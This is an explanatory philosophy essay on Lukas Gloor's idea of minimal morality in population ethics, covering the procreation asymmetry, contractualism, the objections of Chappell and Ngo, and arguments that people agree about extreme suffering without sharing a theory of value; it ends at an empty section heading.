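# Minimal morality: a duty to avoid foreseeable extreme outcomes without a theory of value

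## What is minimal morality, and where does the idea come from?

Minimal morality is the small set of duties that everyone owes to others, regardless of their own goals or their beliefs about what makes a life or an outcome good. The term in this sense comes from Lukas Gloor, who has also written a series of essays on moral anti-realism (roughly, the view that some moral questions have no single correct answer). Gloor set out the idea in *Population Ethics Without Axiology: A Framework* (2022), where he summarizes the duties as "don't be a jerk". He contrasts minimal morality with ambitious morality, which is a person's chosen account of what the most moral or altruistic thing to do would be.

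Minimal morality is an attempt to explain how people who disagree about what is valuable can all be entitled to object to certain extreme outcomes. For example, one person might think that a galaxy full of happy people would be magnificent and worth large sacrifices now. Another might think that nobody loses anything if the galaxy stays empty, because nobody is waiting to be born. Philosophers have argued about this for years. But if someone proposed to build a mind that would suffer for its whole existence and wish throughout that it had never existed, both people would object at once, without first settling their disagreement about the galaxy.

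### The usual order of work

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about who will exist and how many of them there will be. Most writing on it starts from an axiology, a theory of which things or outcomes are good or bad in themselves. Something is good in itself, or has intrinsic value, if it is worth having apart from its effects, and happiness is the usual candidate. Money, by contrast, has instrumental value, since people want it for what it gets them.

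As Gloor describes the standard procedure, philosophers look for the right axiology, or theory of value, and only afterwards ask whether morality contains anything else. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes alone, like to say that everyone wants a better world and that deontologists merely think rights and duties matter more. Debates in population ethics are framed the same way. Totalism is the view that an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, including that of added people. Its opponents are then described as accepting that well-being is valuable but wanting to add a complication, for instance that it seems odd to compare a person's existence with her never having been born. Gloor gives examples from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can. One is a passage on the website Utilitarianism.net that compares a universe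 of flourishing lives with an empty one. To someone who starts with axiology, the passage's question, "How could that not be better than a barren rock?", can only be rhetorical.

Gloor thinks this procedure settles too much before the discussion has begun. He also points to a tension in how people handle disagreement. If one person badly wants to live forever and another, who has thought about it just as carefully, does not, few people would insist that one of them must be wrong. Yet people usually do insist on this when two people disagree about whether to fill the galaxy. Gloor suggests that anyone confident that people may choose their own life goals should rely on that belief and give up the idea of an axiology that applies to everyone. The argument is not conclusive, because a totalist can answer that creating billions of other people is not a private matter in the way that planning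 one's own life is.

### Gloor's alternative

Gloor starts from interests and goals. He uses "goals" for what someone has set out to achieve, while "interests" also include what a being needs to flourish, even if it does not rationally endorse the need. His example is an altruist who wants to devote himself entirely to improving the world. On a broad enough reading of "interests", it would still be better if the altruist did well himself while achieving his aims.

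Gloor also holds that nothing is valuable in itself. Things have conditional value, which means that they matter because they serve the interests or goals of someone who exists or will exist. On his view, a person can still devote her life to bringing about a flourishing long-run future, and take serious risks for it, but she cannot claim that everyone else must do the same.

Minimal morality gives fairly clear guidance when it is settled who will exist and what they want. Under it, people should not trample on one another's interests and goals, and perhaps should help where helping is easy. Even a very ambitious altruist has little to interpret, because doing good to a person with definite wishes mostly means helping her get what she wants. Gloor first called the result "something like preference utilitarianism", the view that one should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible.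 He later claimed only that the two views largely overlap in practice, and only when both people and their goals are fixed. He thinks it would be preposterous to force an unwilling person into a machine that feeds her pleasant experiences, or to kill her to spare her future suffering, and call that care.

A rule to focus on interests and goals is not enough to guide someone who can decide how many people will exist or what they will want, because the decision itself produces those interests and goals. Suppose someone can create either a serene monk, who would be happy but would not have minded never existing, or an explorer hungry for life. The explorer would consider his creation an enormous favour, while the monk would consider his hardly a favour at all. The rule doesn't determine whose standards the creator should use.

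Gloor finds two perspectives here. The first belongs to people who already exist or will exist in any case, and who want various things from the future. He pictures them as technologically advanced settlers in front of a giant garden, with unused land and a long future ahead, deciding what to do with it. He regards this as a question more about purpose than about morality. The second perspective belongs to possible people, who will exist only if someone chooses to create them, and who would want various things from their creators. Nobody can ask them, so Gloor imagines that they have come to exist and asks how they would compare their lives with never having been born. He concedes that this method is very subjective and says that this is partly his point. He finds no further perspective from which to add the two up, so anyone who combines them into a single ranking of futures makes a judgement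 call.

### Frick's criticism of promoting well-being

Gloor built this on the work of two philosophers. The idea of conditional value comes from Johann Frick's paper *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020). There, and at greater length in his dissertation, *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (2014), Frick tries to explain the procreation asymmetry, a common pair of convictions that philosophers have had great trouble justifying. Most people think there is a strong moral reason not to create someone whose life would foreseeably not be worth living. Many also think there is no moral reason to create someone just because her life would be worth living.

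Frick blames the trouble on the assumption that well-being is something to promote, so that we should respond to it by bringing about as much of it as possible. On that assumption, there is no deep difference between making an existing person happier and adding a new happy person, since both increase the total well-being in the world. What Frick calls the Transfer Thesis says that if there is reason to increase a value among those who already have it, there is also reason to create new bearers of it. He thinks this gets the order of explanation backwards: "Human wellbeing matters because people matter – not vice versa."

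Frick's best evidence is how strange the Transfer Thesis looks when applied to other values. If justice were something to promote in this sense, people could have a moral reason to create more people just so that the newcomers could treat one another justly, and no society could be perfectly just, because it could always add members. Promises have the same asymmetry as procreation. Someone who knows she cannot keep a promise has a reason not to make it, but being able to keep a promise is not in itself a reason to make one. Frick also gives a prudential example. A climber without a working oxygen mask has a reason not to climb Mount Everest, but having a working mask is not a reason to climb it.

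The argument behind these analogies starts from the claim that a person's well-being matters because the person matters. She matters because of properties she has, such as having a good of her own and being able to choose ends. Only someone who exists has properties. So if a person who would have been happy never exists, there is nobody whose lack of happiness is a moral concern, and hence no reason to create her for the sake of that happiness.

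That covers only the happy half of the asymmetry. For the miserable half Frick needs a reason that counts against creating someone before she exists, and he gets it by being careful about where the condition goes. Write C for "someone creates a new person" and W for "that person's life is worth living". The reason could arise only once the creation is a fact:

- *Narrow scope:* if C, then there is reason to bring about W.

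Read this way it comes too late, since it is silent until somebody has created the person. Frick instead puts the whole conditional inside the reason:

- *Wide scope:* there is reason to bring it about that (if C, then W).

People can comply with the wide-scope version either by creating nobody or by creating someone and ensuring that her life is good enough. If her life would be miserable whatever anyone did, they can comply only by not creating her. This reasoning applies to the doomed mind in the opening case, and it needs no premise about how valuable happy lives are.

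Philosophers have questioned Frick's account, which needs additional rules of inference to get from wide-scope conditionals to a plain reason not to create. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, examine this reasoning and grant that the account is more plausible than earlier ones. Aaron (2022) is more critical, rejecting the proposed analogies and denying that the absence of a reason to create happy people follows from the idea that beneficence means acting for people's sake. *Against Conditional Beneficence* argues that Frick conflates two distinctions when he speaks of reasons that concern states of affairs. A reader of Gloor's essay objected that keeping a promise only avoids something bad and adds nothing good to the world, so if lives are like promises, the most a life can achieve is not to be a failure. Gloor answered that he takes the analogy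 to be more about the responsibilities of creators than about the worth of a happy life.

Gloor can give that answer because he uses Frick's argument to support a weaker conclusion. Frick wants to establish the asymmetry, while Gloor wants only to show that promoting well-being is optional, and he says explicitly that a person can remain a totalist within his framework. The criticisms still matter a little to him, because if someone showed that concern for people, properly understood, requires creating happy ones, the question he regards as open would have an answer.

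### Heyd on the limits of ethics

The other half of the idea comes from David Heyd's *Genethics* (1992). "Genethics" is his word for the morality of creating people, which covers whether they will exist, how many there will be and what they will be like. Heyd starts from the first chapter of Genesis, in which God looks at everything he has made and finds it very good. In a passage that Gloor quotes, Heyd asks for whom it was good. It could be good for God, for the humans he had created, or simpliciter, meaning good without being good for anyone in particular.

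Heyd himself argues that nothing has value until there is someone for whom things can go well or badly, so he rejects "good full stop". He also rules out the good of the people who might be created, because their existence is what is being decided. That leaves the creators and what they want. Heyd concludes that choices about creating people "lie beyond the borders of ethics". Whether to have another child is such a choice, but whether to move out of a house built with asbestos, so that one's future children stay healthy, is an ordinary moral question.

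McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, points out that on Heyd's view there would be no reason against creating someone whose life contained nothing but intense suffering, even if neither suicide nor euthanasia could ever end it. McMahan finds that impossible to believe. Heyd anticipated this kind of discomfort, and holds that many ordinary convictions about whom not to conceive will survive, but will be justified by the interests and psychology of people who already exist. That justification seems to me to rest on the wrong party's interests, because the two people in the opening case objected on behalf of the doomed mind, and would have objected even if its makers were delighted with it.

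Gloor accepts Heyd's claim that there is no standpoint of "good full stop" but rejects the conclusion that creators answer only to themselves. In his framework, possible people can raise complaints, which are objections that a fair-minded agent cannot defensibly ignore, even if the agent has no wish to benefit the objector. They can also make appeals to a creator who already wants to benefit them. A mind that regrets its own existence has one of the clearest possible complaints.

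### Two moralities

Gloor's fuller description of minimal morality is respect for the fact that other people's interests and goals may differ from one's own. It demands little, so it is compatible with a life devoted to chess or making money. It resembles a social contract in spirit but does not depend on getting anything back, so Gloor can extend it to animals and future generations. It consists mostly of not causing harm, though he sees no principled reason to exclude every duty to help. For example, he agrees that it covers the philosopher Peter Singer's case of a passer-by who could easily rescue a drowning child. He admits that he leaves its reach beyond such cases vague.

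Michael Moehler also uses the term "minimal morality", but for part of a social contract theory. Ruwen Ogien's "minimal ethics" is different from both.

Ambitious morality is for people who find minimal morality insufficient. Under minimal morality, someone making a choice about creating people has to pick a permissible option, but a committed altruist wants to know which option is best. Gloor insists that minimal morality is not just a less demanding version of ambitious morality. If there were one true axiology, an undemanding morality would mean pursuing the same values with less effort. Without one, the minimal duties protect everybody's interests and goals, including those of people who don't care about altruism.

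His examples from family life show how the pieces fit together:

- People may decide against having children, because they can choose their own goals.
- They may also have as many children as they like, provided that they can expect the children to be happy. The freedom comes from people's right to choose their goals, and the proviso comes from minimal morality.
- All parents owe their children a high degree of care, which is minimal morality again.
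- Joanne may campaign for anti-natalism, which opposes creating new people, and Marianne may campaign for totalism, as long as both stay within the bounds of civil society.

Anyone who started with axiology would have to say that the answer to most of these depends on which axiology is correct, including whether a childless couple has done anything wrong. The duty of care also shows that minimal morality can include heavy burdens, since Gloor counts raising one's child well as part of not being a jerk. The duty is undemanding in the sense that nobody has to take it on. As with Frick's promises, the obligation falls on those who have created someone to whom they owe it.

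Gloor lists three ambitious moralities for people who want to go beyond minimal morality, without claiming that the list is complete. He calls each one "subjectivist" because he thinks of them as personal commitments.

A *person-affecting* altruist focuses on helping people who exist or are sure to exist, and gives possible people only the protections of minimal morality. Critics often object that person-affecting views have no good answer about what is best for new people. Gloor replies that people who hold these views may not be trying to answer that question, since they have already decided that helping existing people comes first.

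*Totalists* and *anti-natalists* both count the appeals of possible people as fully as anyone else's, but they prioritize different possible people. Totalists give priority to those who would see themselves as benefiting from a happy existence, while anti-natalists give priority to those who would not mind never existing and who want above all to avoid a bad life. Gloor thinks an altruist has to choose between putting existing people first and doing what is best for possible people, because possible people are so numerous that they dominate in practice once they count equally.

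### The comparison with athletic fitness

Gloor calls these positions equally defensible and compares them to ideals of athletic fitness. A sprinter, a marathon runner and someone who exercises to protect her heart train differently, but all have a fair claim to be pursuing fitness, and there is no further fact about what fitness really is that would prove two of them wrong. Someone who wants to become ideally fit will discover this at some point, and she can then specialise or remain undecided. Gloor's advice is to notice which aspects of fitness she feels drawn to. He thinks "doing the most altruistic thing" works the same way. Some answers can still be wrong, just as a person who gets out of breath on the stairs is unfit by any of these standards.

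The comparison is helpful but somewhat understates the conflict. Sprinters do not get in the way of marathon runners, whereas totalists and anti-natalists want opposite things done with the same galaxy. Gloor is aware of this, and in a note he distinguishes concepts that are merely fuzzy at the edges from those that lead to opposite decisions depending on how someone fills them in. When a reader asked about the conflict, he answered with a political example. A Democrat can campaign and vote against her Republican neighbour without poisoning him on election day, because she also cares about democracy. Similarly, Gloor would use his convictions about suffering to "cast a vote" on the future, but would not act on them alone in ways that are bad for people with other moral views.

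The title of Gloor's essay is slightly misleading, as he came to agree. Richard Ngo objected that a person can hold an axiology without thinking it objectively correct. A hedonist, for example, might believe that pleasant experiences are good for people whether or not they want them, but regard this as her own view and not as the truth. Ngo thought most of what Gloor had written about minimal morality was compatible with this. Gloor answered that he had meant it to be, and that "population ethics without an objective axiology" would have been more accurate, but he had dropped "objective" to make the title catchier. Totalists and anti-natalists can keep their theories of value, because the claim is only that the minimal duties do not rest on any of them.

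That independence makes the idea attractive to people who worry about suffering risks, or s-risks: risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. Arguments for working on s-risks often start from suffering-focused ethics, moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering, so anyone who rejects those views can dismiss the work too. A duty that totalists, anti-natalists and people with no opinion on population ethics could all accept would give them a reason to help without requiring them to adopt suffering-focused ethics. Gloor's essay provides the vocabulary for such an argument, but the argument itself is a reconstruction from several authors' work.

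## Why would the duty bind people who already have a fuller moral theory?

A committed totalist already has a theory of how to treat other people, which is to do whatever leads to the most well-being. She has no use for minimal morality if it requires the same actions, and she needs a reason to follow it if it requires different ones. Gloor thinks she has a reason, because minimal morality often has "its own authority" and isn't just an easier version of what she already believes.

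Minimal morality would be only an easier version of a fuller moral theory if, for example, hedonism were the one correct theory of value, so that only pleasure and pain counted. Gloor says that minimal morality would then be whichever undemanding social rules had the best results by utilitarian standards.

### Two neighbours with two minimums

Gloor argues against this picture by pointing out that thoughtful people hold different ambitious moralities. If Joanne the anti-natalist and Marianne the totalist each got her minimum by asking for a small, easy contribution to her own cause, Joanne's minimum would include helping to keep the galaxy empty, and Marianne's would include helping to fill it. A neighbour with no opinion on the question would be a jerk by one standard or the other, whatever he did. Gloor says this defeats the purpose, which was to set a standard that is fair to everyone.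 He therefore describes minimal morality as "the largest common denominator" among attempts to say what the most altruistic thing to do is.

If people who disagree are to share one fair standard, it can't come from any of their ambitious moralities. This argument doesn't show that they must want such a standard. Gloor supports that further claim with what he calls a pro-social instinct to follow norms of fairness, and with an observation about why people adopt ambitious moralities. Someone who takes up effective altruism has usually found ordinary decency insufficient rather than mistaken. This is probably true of most altruists, but not of a totalist who has concluded that decency was only ever a rule of thumb for increasing total value.

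### Scanlon's test and who gets to object

Gloor calls minimal morality contractualist in spirit. Contractualist theories hold that moral rules are the ones people could agree to live by. The best-known modern version comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. To apply the test, we compare the burden that a principle permitting the act would put on the person it treats worst with what other people would have to bear if the act were forbidden. If the first burden is clearly heavier, that person can reasonably reject the principle.

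Each person objects only on her own behalf, so small benefits to many people do not add up. In Scanlon's example, a technician named Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in the transmitter room of a television station during a World Cup match. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast. Scanlon thinks they must do so however many people are watching, because no single viewer has an objection nearly as strong as Jones's.

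"Reasonably" concerns what people can justify to one another, not what is in their own interest. Scanlon imagines neighbours negotiating over water rights with a landowner who already controls most of the water. It would be reasonable for them to insist that everyone get some minimum supply, though it might be foolish, since the landowner doesn't need them and may get angry. People's objections count just as much when their bargaining position is weak.

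Scanlon meant his test to cover only the part of morality about what people owe one another, which leaves room for other ideals. Gloor divides morality in a similar way, though he does not work through Scanlon's test, and reading his "complaints" as reasonable rejections is a reconstruction. He calls his own version low-demanding contractualism. The high-demanding kind, as he describes it, would require everyone to pursue only altruistic goals.

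Contractualists have often had trouble with beings who cannot take part in an agreement. In John Rawls's version, rational agents choose the rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be. In *Contractualism and Animals*, Peter Carruthers assumes for simplicity that no animal is a rational agent in the relevant sense, and concludes that animals have no moral standing of their own. Rawls tried to give future generations a claim by having the agents choose on behalf of family lines, but this doesn't help animals, and it works poorly for people who have no children or don't care about their descendants.

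Gloor includes animals and future generations more simply, because he doesn't make fairness depend on getting anything back. A person who wouldn't cheat a stranger she will never meet again already treats fairness this way. Someone else can work out what animals and future generations could object to, much as Scanlon considered letting trustees object on behalf of animals.

### Moehler's attempt to manage without fairness

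Michael Moehler's book *Minimal Morality* (2018) uses the same name for a different theory. Moehler (2019) describes that theory as having two levels, traditional morality and a purely instrumental level meant to apply even to people who are not moral in the ordinary sense. If the second level worked, it would bind totalists, anti-natalists and amoral people alike, because each would have a selfish reason to comply.

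*Morals From Rationality Alone?* (Messina and Wiens 2020) reconstructs Moehler's argument for the second level. This level applies to conflicts in which the parties have no shared conventions, cannot settle the matter by their own moral principles or by arbitration, and are ready to use violence. Moehler assumes that they are nevertheless prudent and prefer peace on nearly any terms to a fight. His "weak principle of universalization" requires them to pursue their interests only in ways that leave their opponents at least a minimum standard of living, if resources allow. Above that minimum, each side gets what its bargaining power secures.

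The principle modifies John Nash's solution to the problem of bargaining. Suppose two parties are dividing an amount V, and would end up with d₁ and d₂ if they failed to agree. Nash's solution is the division (x₁, x₂) that makes the following product as large as possible:

(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂), where x₁ + x₂ = V

If each party values the goods in proportion to their quantity, each gets its fallback plus half of what remains. Suppose two farmers are dividing 100 sacks of grain, and after a fight the strong one would have 50 sacks and the weak one none. Nash's solution gives the strong farmer 75 sacks and the weak one 25. If a farmer needs 30 sacks to live, a share of 25 leaves the weak farmer with little to lose by fighting. Moehler's principle raises her fallback to 30 before the division, which changes the split to 60 and 40.

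The strong farmer accepts this because of what Moehler calls natural equality, the fact that even the weakest party to a conflict can kill the strongest. In effect, he accepts it in exchange for his safety. But then the principle protects only those who are dangerous when desperate. *The Weak Principle of Universalization and the Vulnerable* (Cooper 2019) takes up this kind of worry, examining how well the principle can protect non-human animals, people with little bargaining power and people whom past injustices have left worse off. People born in three hundred years are in an even weaker position, since they cannot threaten anyone alive today. The makers of the doomed mind from the opening case can decide whether it exists at all. Moehler's first level might still protect such beings where the people in charge share a concern for them, but the second level is for situations in which no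 shared concern remains.

Self-interest may not be enough even among people who can hurt each other. Messina and Wiens model the conflict as a game that two players repeat indefinitely. In each round, each player chooses Moehler's principle, a rule that gives everything to one side, or a rule that gives everything to the other, and the players fight unless their choices match. Messina and Wiens find that Moehler's conclusion follows only with assumptions that go beyond the standard conception of rationality. They argue that he must give up either the principle or the ambition of justifying it by rationality alone. They also note that his theory does not cover people who would rather fight than give up their favourite moral principle. These people hold their fuller moral theory most stubbornly, so Moehler's second level does not address the case where the question of authority is hardest.

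Gloor has the opposite problem. He starts from fairness, so he can protect hens and unborn people, but he has no reason to offer the gangster, who doesn't care about fairness.

### Chappell's objection

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who defends utilitarianism, raised the most direct objection to the claim of authority in a comment on Gloor's essay. He asked why a standpoint should have *more* authority when the correct ambitious morality isn't guiding it. Any decent ambitious morality already takes everybody's interests into account, including those of people who reject it. If it does so correctly, then a rule that departs from it must be giving someone's interests the wrong weight. (Chappell also thinks that attempts at a neutral standard tend to beg the question, which is a separate complaint.)

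Chappell would rather define the minimum by effort. Morality can require a limited amount of effort from each person and still direct that effort towards the best results. If there is an easy way to make the world vastly better, the minimum includes taking it, and ambitious people are those who put in more effort than morality requires. This would appeal to anyone with a fuller theory, because she would never have to choose between her theory and the minimum.

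Gloor replied that he regards cooperating with people and caring for them as separate perspectives, because he thinks "the most altruistic thing to do" has no single correct interpretation. If he thought it had one, he would see things as Chappell does. As it is, he doesn't see contractualists and consequentialists as climbing the same mountain from different sides, an image Derek Parfit made famous.

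Gloor's and Chappell's accounts often agree in practice. Imagine an anti-natalist who can press a button to create a paradise in which one inhabitant will suffer a pinprick. Gloor thinks she would be a jerk not to press it, even though her own ambitious morality counts the pinprick against the paradise, because some existing people would presumably want the paradise very much and granting their wish would require almost no sacrifice from her. Chappell would want her to press it for the inhabitants' sake, because he thinks the happiness of possible people is itself a reason to prefer a world that contains them. If no existing person cared whether the paradise came about, Gloor's reason to press the button would disappear, but Chappell's would remain.

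So the dispute depends on whether moral realism is true, the view that moral questions have correct answers that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. If population ethics has a correct answer, a minimum that ignores it seems to make concessions to mistaken views. But if several answers are equally defensible, building the minimum on one of them seems to impose that answer on everyone else. Gloor does not claim to be certain, but his default view is that several answers are equally defensible, because people have to start by assuming something about what they care about, and he sees no uncontroversial way to extend concern for interests to cases where the interests are not yet fixed.

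A realist could still have reasons to accept the minimum. Chappell wondered whether moral uncertainty might be one. A totalist who gives her theory a 60% chance of being right might well avoid acts that every serious rival condemns, though the minimum would then be a sensible hedge with no authority of its own. She might also come to believe, consistently with realism, that the correct theory has a part like Scanlon's, in which people owe one another justifications whatever the totals are. Anti-realism does not guarantee Gloor's conclusion either, because someone who regards her totalism as a personal commitment can regard fairness as a weaker one.

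### Care, cooperation and power

Richard Ngo offers another explanation of why the two moralities feel separate. In *Moral strategies at different capability levels* (2022), he distinguishes three ways of being altruistic towards someone. Care-morality means promoting her welfare, as the altruist defines it. Cooperation-morality means promoting her ability to achieve her goals, as she defines them, and includes honesty and fairness. Deference-morality means obeying her.

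Ngo thinks each attitude suits a different balance of power. Care makes most sense towards those who are much less capable than oneself, such as infants and animals, cooperation towards those who are roughly as capable, and deference towards trustworthy agents who are much more capable. People who apply only care to their equals can easily get into conflict with them, because the equals may have a different idea of welfare and can't fully trust the motives of those who care for them. Gloor read Ngo's essay while finishing his own, and used these terms to describe minimal morality as cooperative and ambitious morality as caring.

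On this account, a totalist has a good reason to cooperate with anti-natalists who are as powerful as she is. Ngo notes that cooperation between equals can be rational even for selfish people, although in practice they do better by relying on ingrained habits than by calculating each time. But the totalist's reason to cooperate weakens as the gap in power grows. A creator has more power over a new mind than anyone has over an adult human, and doesn't need the mind's help or have to fear its revenge.

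The creator also chooses what the mind will want. Ngo points out that if helping people achieve their goals were the main thing, one could create people with easy goals, such as wanting grass to be green. A reader replied that the same trick works for happiness, since one could create people who are ecstatic about green grass. Another reader raised a harder case. Brainwashing a human being to want nothing except to play tic-tac-toe would clearly fail to respect her. But if someone builds an artificial mind that wants only this from the start, and then lets it play, it is hard to say whom he has harmed.

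Ngo's compromise is to care about the welfare of everyone who exists or might exist, but to care about agency mainly for those who already exist. Gloor doesn't want the treatment of new minds to depend on whether people happen to care about them. He holds that even a minimally moral creator would reject the principle that might makes right, so creators owe something to the minds they make. This is a cooperative duty, although by Ngo's reasoning cooperation has lost its usual support in this situation. The duty must require more than respecting the mind's goals, because otherwise a creator could satisfy it by choosing convenient ones. The standard for choosing the goals has to come from something other than those goals, and it will probably look a lot like care.

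### The drowning child

Gloor counts the rescue of Singer's drowning child as part of minimal morality, so he rejects the strict libertarian view that people only ever have to refrain from harm. The duty is still mostly about avoiding harm, partly because that is usually easier than helping. A person can do almost anything without pushing a child into a pond, but if a child is already drowning, only a rescue will fulfill the duty.

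Singer used the case to argue that people in rich countries should give much more money to relieve poverty abroad. A reader asked Gloor whether charitable giving, or even protecting future generations, might also become something that only a jerk would refuse. Gloor agreed about the drowning child, but saw only an indirect case for protecting future generations. If protecting them means ensuring that happy people will exist, he thinks nobody has to care about it for its own sake. But many existing people care about it deeply, and others owe some consideration to what those people want, provided this requires little sacrifice.

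Gloor sets two limits on the duty. Choosing the lesser of several evils is always defensible, and so is frustrating someone's interests if avoiding it would be "quite demanding". The second limit seems harmless when those interests are small, but it is much too generous when the harm is extreme. A manufacturer who would go bankrupt unless he poisoned a river faces a very demanding alternative, and few people would accept this as an excuse. Scanlon's test handles the case better because it compares the manufacturer's burden with the burdens of the people downstream. The more harm a person would otherwise do, the greater the burden she must accept. Gloor does not state such a sliding scale, but a duty to avoid extreme outcomes needs one, since otherwise it would not apply whenever avoiding them is quite demanding.

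### How strong can a common denominator be?

Gloor thinks the main appeal of minimal morality is that it is uncontroversial, and a common denominator seems a natural way to achieve this. But the method has a built-in weakness. Let F₁, F₂ and so on be the sets of acts that each admitted moral view forbids. An act is off limits for everyone only if it belongs to all of these sets:

F_min = F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ … ∩ Fₙ

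A duty that forbids only what every moral theory on a list forbids cannot forbid more than the most permissive theory does. If the list includes a libertarian theory that denies any duty of rescue, a passer-by may leave a child to drown in a pond. If it includes Heyd's view that creators answer only to existing people, makers who want to build a doomed mind may do so.

The common denominator can also be weaker than every view on the list. Suppose one view requires people to give a tenth of their income to the poor, and another requires them to spend the same amount on relieving animal suffering. Both views are fairly demanding, but the common denominator requires neither donation because the two views don't share either requirement.

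Gloor can avoid these results by counting only defensible views and judging the libertarian's and Heyd's views indefensible on these points. The strength of the duty then depends on how he decides which views are defensible. If he excludes a view *because* it permits abandoning the child, he is relying on a conviction about rescue that does not come from the overlap, and the people he has excluded will find the duty controversial.

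Gloor's button example suggests that he doesn't really mean an overlap of ambitious moralities. The anti-natalist's ambitious morality tells her not to create the paradise, and Gloor says she would be a jerk to follow it. A common denominator that included her view couldn't require her to press the button. Her duty to press it comes from a fair arrangement between people who hold different theories, and she owes it to the others in that arrangement who want the paradise.

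Basing the duty on fairness makes it stronger than an overlap could, and fits the claim that minimal morality has its own authority. But it also makes fairness a substantive moral premise, which some people with fuller theories will reject, including the totalist who values fairness only when it raises the total. Gloor has no argument that starts from the totalist's own premises.

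## Can an outcome be called extreme without a theory of value?

Fairness may explain why totalists and anti-natalists owe each other something, but it doesn't determine which outcomes are bad enough for everyone to avoid. Calling an outcome extreme means calling it very bad, and Gloor wants to manage without a theory of what is good and bad. Whether this is possible depends on what such a theory would be about. Being neutral about value could mean taking no position on whether moral truths are objective, on what makes a life go well, or on whether adding happy lives makes the world better.

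### What the duty can leave open

In *Population Ethics Without Axiology*, Gloor rejects only the claim that one theory of value is objectively true. People can identify an extreme outcome without taking a position on that claim. A realist and an anti-realist can agree that a billion people in agony would be an extreme outcome, just as mathematicians can agree that seven is prime while disagreeing about whether numbers exist. Their disagreement affects the explanation of why anyone has a duty to avoid such outcomes, but not which outcomes the duty covers.

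It is harder to avoid taking sides on what makes a life go well. Hedonists think only pleasure and pain count. Desire theorists think a person's life goes well if she gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. These theories agree about the worst cases, though for different reasons. Consider a prisoner in constant agony who begs for it to stop. Hedonists would say her life is going badly because she is in pain, desire theorists because she isn't getting what she wants most, and objective-list theorists because of both the pain and everything missing from her life.

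The agreement breaks down if someone can choose what the victim wants. Suppose an engineer designs a mind to be always miserable but to strongly prefer existing to not existing. A simple desire theory might count its life as worth living. Gloor disagrees, and cites creating such a mind as an example of something open to complaint. He can say this because his "interests" include needs as well as wishes, though he admits that he has no precise account of what makes something conditionally valuable. Someone who thinks that only preferences count would have to reject his example. The duty therefore depends on at least one claim about well-being, that misery can make a life bad even for someone who wants to go on living it.

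The question that the duty must leave open is whether adding happy lives makes the world better, because it is supposed to unite people who disagree about exactly this. It can do so if "extreme" describes the lives in an outcome and not the value of the whole. Gloor gives no definition, but one can reconstruct one that fits his purposes. Let w_k(i) be how well individual i's life goes according to theory of well-being k, where zero is a life that is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. Let T_k be a threshold for severe misery on that theory. An outcome is extreme if it contains at least N lives for which

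w_k(i) < −T_k, for every defensible theory k

One can apply this definition without adding up happy and miserable lives. Its thresholds are judgement calls, but so are those for calling something a famine. The more serious limitation is that an outcome can be extreme in this sense without being bad overall. A totalist can agree that a world contains an enormous number of terrible lives and still be glad that it exists, if it also contains enough happy ones.

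### The argument that people agree about evils

Several philosophers have thought that people can agree more easily on what is terrible than on what is good. Karl Popper, who wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) during the Second World War, proposed that people should demand the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness for the greatest number. His reason was partly political, since anyone who wants to build an ideal society needs other people to share the ideal and will be tempted to use force on those who don't. In his lecture "Utopia and Violence" (1947), Popper argued that people can agree through discussion on which existing evils are the most intolerable much more easily than they can agree on an ideal. He wanted governments to fight poverty and disease directly and leave the pursuit of happiness mostly to private effort. Knutsson and Vinding, in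 an introduction to suffering-focused ethics, describe a class of similar views, which make reducing suffering the main aim of public policy but allow people other aims in private life.

The political argument relies on very little theory of value, but Popper combined it with a moral argument that relies on more. He thought that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, that there is no similar call to make a contented person happier, and that one person's pleasure cannot outweigh another's pain. A totalist rejects the last claim. R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that a ruler who aimed only to minimise suffering ought to destroy humanity painlessly if he could. This is a problem for the moral argument but hardly for the political one, since people who meet to discuss the most intolerable evils are unlikely to agree on extinction as the remedy.

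In *Common Morality* (2004), Bernard Gert says that every rational person wants to avoid death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure, unless she has an adequate reason to accept them, as a patient does when she agrees to a painful operation. Rational people can otherwise want almost anything. Moral rules against killing, hurting and disabling people protect everyone from harms they all want to avoid.

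Gert's list is a short theory of what is bad for people, and the item "loss of pleasure" also implies that pleasure is good, because losing it would not matter if it were worth nothing. This doesn't commit him to totalism, since a loss of pleasure requires somebody who loses it. Ranking the harms is a bigger difficulty. Gert accepts that rational people can rank them differently, so that one patient would rather die than endure severe pain and another would not. Death and pain are both on the list, but the list doesn't determine whether extinction or mass torment is the more extreme outcome. Gert also accepts that rational people disagree about how far morality protects animals and other beings who are not moral agents.

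In "The Liberalism of Fear" (1989), the political theorist Judith Shklar treats cruelty as the worst evil and bases politics on avoiding it and the fear it creates, without naming a highest good for everyone to pursue. People with very different ideas of a good life can all fear the secret police. Shklar knew that putting cruelty first was itself a ranking, and in *Ordinary Vices* (1984) she contrasts it with the traditional Christian ranking, in which pride is worse because it is an offence against God. By cruelty she mainly means the strong deliberately inflicting pain on the weak, which requires someone to be cruel. If a programming error made ten billion artificial minds suffer, nobody would have been cruel to them, but the outcome would be as extreme as if someone had caused the suffering deliberately.

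The French philosopher Ruwen Ogien comes closest to doing without any view of the good life. Under the minimal ethics he defends in *L'éthique aujourd'hui* (2007), people must avoid harming others and give everyone equal consideration, but they have no duties to themselves, and what consenting adults do together is their own business. Ogien still has to say what counts as harm, however, and he wants to exclude victimless offences such as blasphemy. If someone creates a being who suffers terribly, it is unclear whether the being is a victim of harm in the ordinary sense, because it would not have existed otherwise and so could not have been better off.

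All four writers need some judgement about what is bad for people, and all can condemn at least the deliberate infliction of severe pain. None has to say whether a happy life is worth adding to the world. To that extent the argument supports Gloor. But it mostly concerns evils one at a time, and real outcomes contain many things at once.

### Four outcomes

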